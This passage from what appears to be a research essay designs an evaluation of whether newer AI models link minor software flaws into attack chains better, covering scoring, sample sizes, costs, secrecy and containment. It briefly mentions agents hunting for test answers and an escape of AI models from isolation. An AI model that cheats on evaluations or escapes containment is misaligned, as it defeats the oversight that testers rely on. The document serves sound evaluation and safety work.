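### Models, budgets and people

The test needs at least three or four generations of models from one developer, and preferably from each of two. Every model should run in the same harness with the same token budget and with added safeguards off, and the test should be repeated at several budget sizes. A harness that suits one model may handicap another, so it is worth using a second harness too. Developers eventually withdraw old models, so it helps to include some that anyone can download, which testers can keep and run again years later.

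Experienced security testers should also attempt some of the applications. If they link the supplied flaws easily, a model with a high score has caught up on routine work. If they fail on most applications, the chains may be too obscure for us to learn much about real attacks. The testers and the models need the same instructions, including the warning about decoys, or the comparison will have the same weakness as Horizon3's decoy study. No tester should attempt the same application in two conditions, because people remember what they found. A model can do so if it starts afresh each time.

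### Scoring links and attacks separately

In the linking condition, the main scores are link recall, which is the share of true links that the model reports, and the share of decoys that it reports as links. Subtracting the decoy share from link recall gives a simple measure of how well the model tells true links from decoys. A model that reports everything scores 100% on both, so the difference is zero. A model that reports 64% of the true links and 10% of the decoys has a difference of 54 percentage points.

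If a model reports a link that the testers didn't plan, a working attack inside the test environment can confirm that the link is real. Requiring a working attack for every link would be slow, because an AI agent that Wang and colleagues tried took over an hour on average to set up an application and produce one working exploit.

In the unaided condition, the model must complete the attack, for example by retrieving a random secret that no permitted action reveals. The testers then run the same attack on each copy of the application that has one flaw repaired. If the attack still works on any of these copies, it didn't need the repaired flaw, and the model did not complete the planned chain. This check also detects attacks that rely on a serious flaw left in the new application by accident.

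A system should get credit for linking flaws only if it does more than report suspicious code. Steinberg and Gal ran Semgrep, an ordinary rule-based scanner, on their finished chains, and it flagged 43.7% of them even though it doesn't analyze how separate changes combine.

### How many applications the test needs

The number of applications depends on how large an improvement the test has to detect. In the invented three-flaw chain used earlier, a system that had all the flaws made both links 25% of the time, and a better linker did so 64% of the time. Call these success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their average *p̄*. The number of applications needed for each model is

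*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a difference of the given size when it exists. For 25% and 64%, the top of the fraction is about 3.69 and the bottom is about 0.152, so the test needs about 25 applications.

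| Older model's success rate | Newer model's success rate | Applications needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64% | about 25 |
| 25% | 44% | about 100 |
| 25% | 35% | about 330 |

The formula assumes the samples are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict any other. This test would violate that assumption in two ways, which have opposite effects.

All the models attempt the same applications, and an application that is hard for one model is probably hard for another. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking advantage of this by comparing two models task by task rather than comparing their averages. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the paper's formula reduces the number of applications needed to distinguish a 25% success rate from a 35% one from about 330 to about 165.

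If the applications are similar, the test needs more of them, because each adds less new information. Miller gives the example of a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the margin of error, so a test with that problem would need about nine times as many questions for the same precision. Several chains in one application, or several applications built from one template, should therefore count as a group.

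Running each task more than once makes the average score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's illustration, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across tasks. Four runs per task then halve the variance of the average score compared with one run, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Under that assumption, four runs on each of 165 applications would give about the same precision as one run on each of 330. Repeating runs may be the cheaper option, since building an application probably costs more than running a model on it.

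Repeating the same tasks can add little information to a test. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, used 36 tasks with 13 repeats each, for 468 comparisons per model. Because repeats of the same task gave similar results, those 468 comparisons were equivalent to about 38 to 195 independent ones, depending on the model and the outcome.

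Testers who want to draw conclusions about linking flaws in general also have to account for their choice of applications. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

If a test compares many models, some pairs will differ by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After a correction for all 36 possible pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Six models would form 15 pairs, and a strict correction for these would raise the number of applications needed from about 330 to about 600. Naming one main comparison in advance, such as the oldest model against the newest, would require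 fewer applications.

### When a result counts as a refutation

A test that finds no improvement may simply have been too small to detect one. If the success rate at linking flaws rose from 25% to 35%, a test with 25 applications per model would detect the difference only about 12% of the time. Testers should therefore state beforehand the smallest improvement that would matter, and reject the claim only if the results rule out an improvement that large.

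Even a small test could refute the most dramatic version of the claim. Suppose two models both succeed about 25% of the time. If each is tested on 25 independent applications, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 24 percentage points. That result would rule out a rise from 25% to 64%, but not a rise to 35%. With 330 applications each, the margin is below 7 points, which would rule out both.

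The table shows what each pattern would mean when a newer model is compared with an older one. "Same" means the results rule out an improvement large enough to matter.

| Finding | Linking supplied flaws | Unaided attacks | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | Same | Better | Models complete more chains, but they do not link better |
| Same | Better | Better | Models complete more chains and link better, and linking has improved more than finding |
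| Better | Better | Better | Models complete more chains and link better, but the sizes of the gains must show which skill improved more |
| Same or better | Better | Same | Models link better when they know the parts, but they do not complete more chains |
| Same | Same | Better | Models complete more chains because of something else, such as exploit writing or persistence |
| Same | Same | Same | Models neither complete more chains nor link better |
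| Any | More true links and equally more decoys | Any | Models report links more freely, but do not link better |

Testing the claim that linking has improved more than other skills also requires a comparison with exploit writing. To measure exploit writing, testers can take the attempts in the unaided condition where a model identified the whole chain, and count how many produced a working attack.

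None of these patterns shows whether models look for parts because of their role in the attack. Only the variation with a missing part can refute that version of the claim.

### Cost, secrecy and safety

With four models, three conditions and one run of each, 25 applications require 300 runs and 330 applications require 3,960. At AISI's estimate of $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6, the smaller test would cost about $25,000 and the larger about $340,000. Runs in the linking condition should cost less, since the model doesn't have to search for the flaws. Building the applications may be the larger expense. If half the candidates fail, as in MOSAIC-Bench, the testers would have to build about 660 to get 330.

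Keeping the applications private is difficult when a commercial model runs on its developer's computers, because the developer receives everything the model reads. Testers can ask for a contract that forbids the developer from keeping the data or training on it. They can also hold some applications back for later generations of models, and run the older models on those applications at the same time. Developers can also bring their models to the test. NIST (2026) has started a general AI testing programme that evaluates models on unseen data in a closed environment.

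Agents may look for the answers to the test. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if flaws in software components are exploitable. To guard against cheating, it kept the answers outside each agent's isolated environment and deleted the code's change history. In a test with planted flaws, that history could show exactly where someone had added them. The answers came from the researchers' own experts and were not online, so an agent with web access could read about a flaw without finding the answer.

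Containment matters more here than in most tests because capable models in the unaided condition are asked to break into applications. The escape of OpenAI's models in July showed that one layer of isolation may not be enough. The target applications should have invented users and passwords and run on machines with no route to the internet. A separate system should pass text between the model and these machines, and a person should be able to stop a run when an alarm shows activity outside the target.

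Publishing everything would let others check the results, but it would also reveal the answers and supply working attacks. Steinberg and Gal released the attack programs and model solutions for their applications, arguing that attackers can already use the method and defenders need a way to test for it. Their chains use invented credentials and contain no undisclosed flaws in real products. But future models may train on these chains, so they cannot serve as a private test.

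The researchers could publish the full method, the scoring rules, the severity ratings and every model's scores, but withhold the applications' code. They could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each application before the first run. When they retire an application and release its code, outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody altered it after seeing the results. Until then, an independent institute could rerun a sample of the tests.

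### What existing studies already supply

Researchers have built most of the pieces of such a test separately. Wang and colleagues have a measure of linking and a verified set of 307 parts. Steinberg and Gal have a criterion for a true combination and a reliable way to check it. AISI has compared several generations of models at equal token budgets. ExploitBench has automatic proofs based on random secrets and a variant that urges models to continue.

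None of these studies gives several generations of models the same list of independently rated minor flaws and scores only the links. The quickest first test would be to give older and newer models from one developer the parts from the ChainAgent study. The applications in that study are public and the parts have no severity scores, so a rise in link recall could come from memorised answers or from chains that include a serious flaw. If link recall did not rise even with those advantages, that would be early evidence against the claim.
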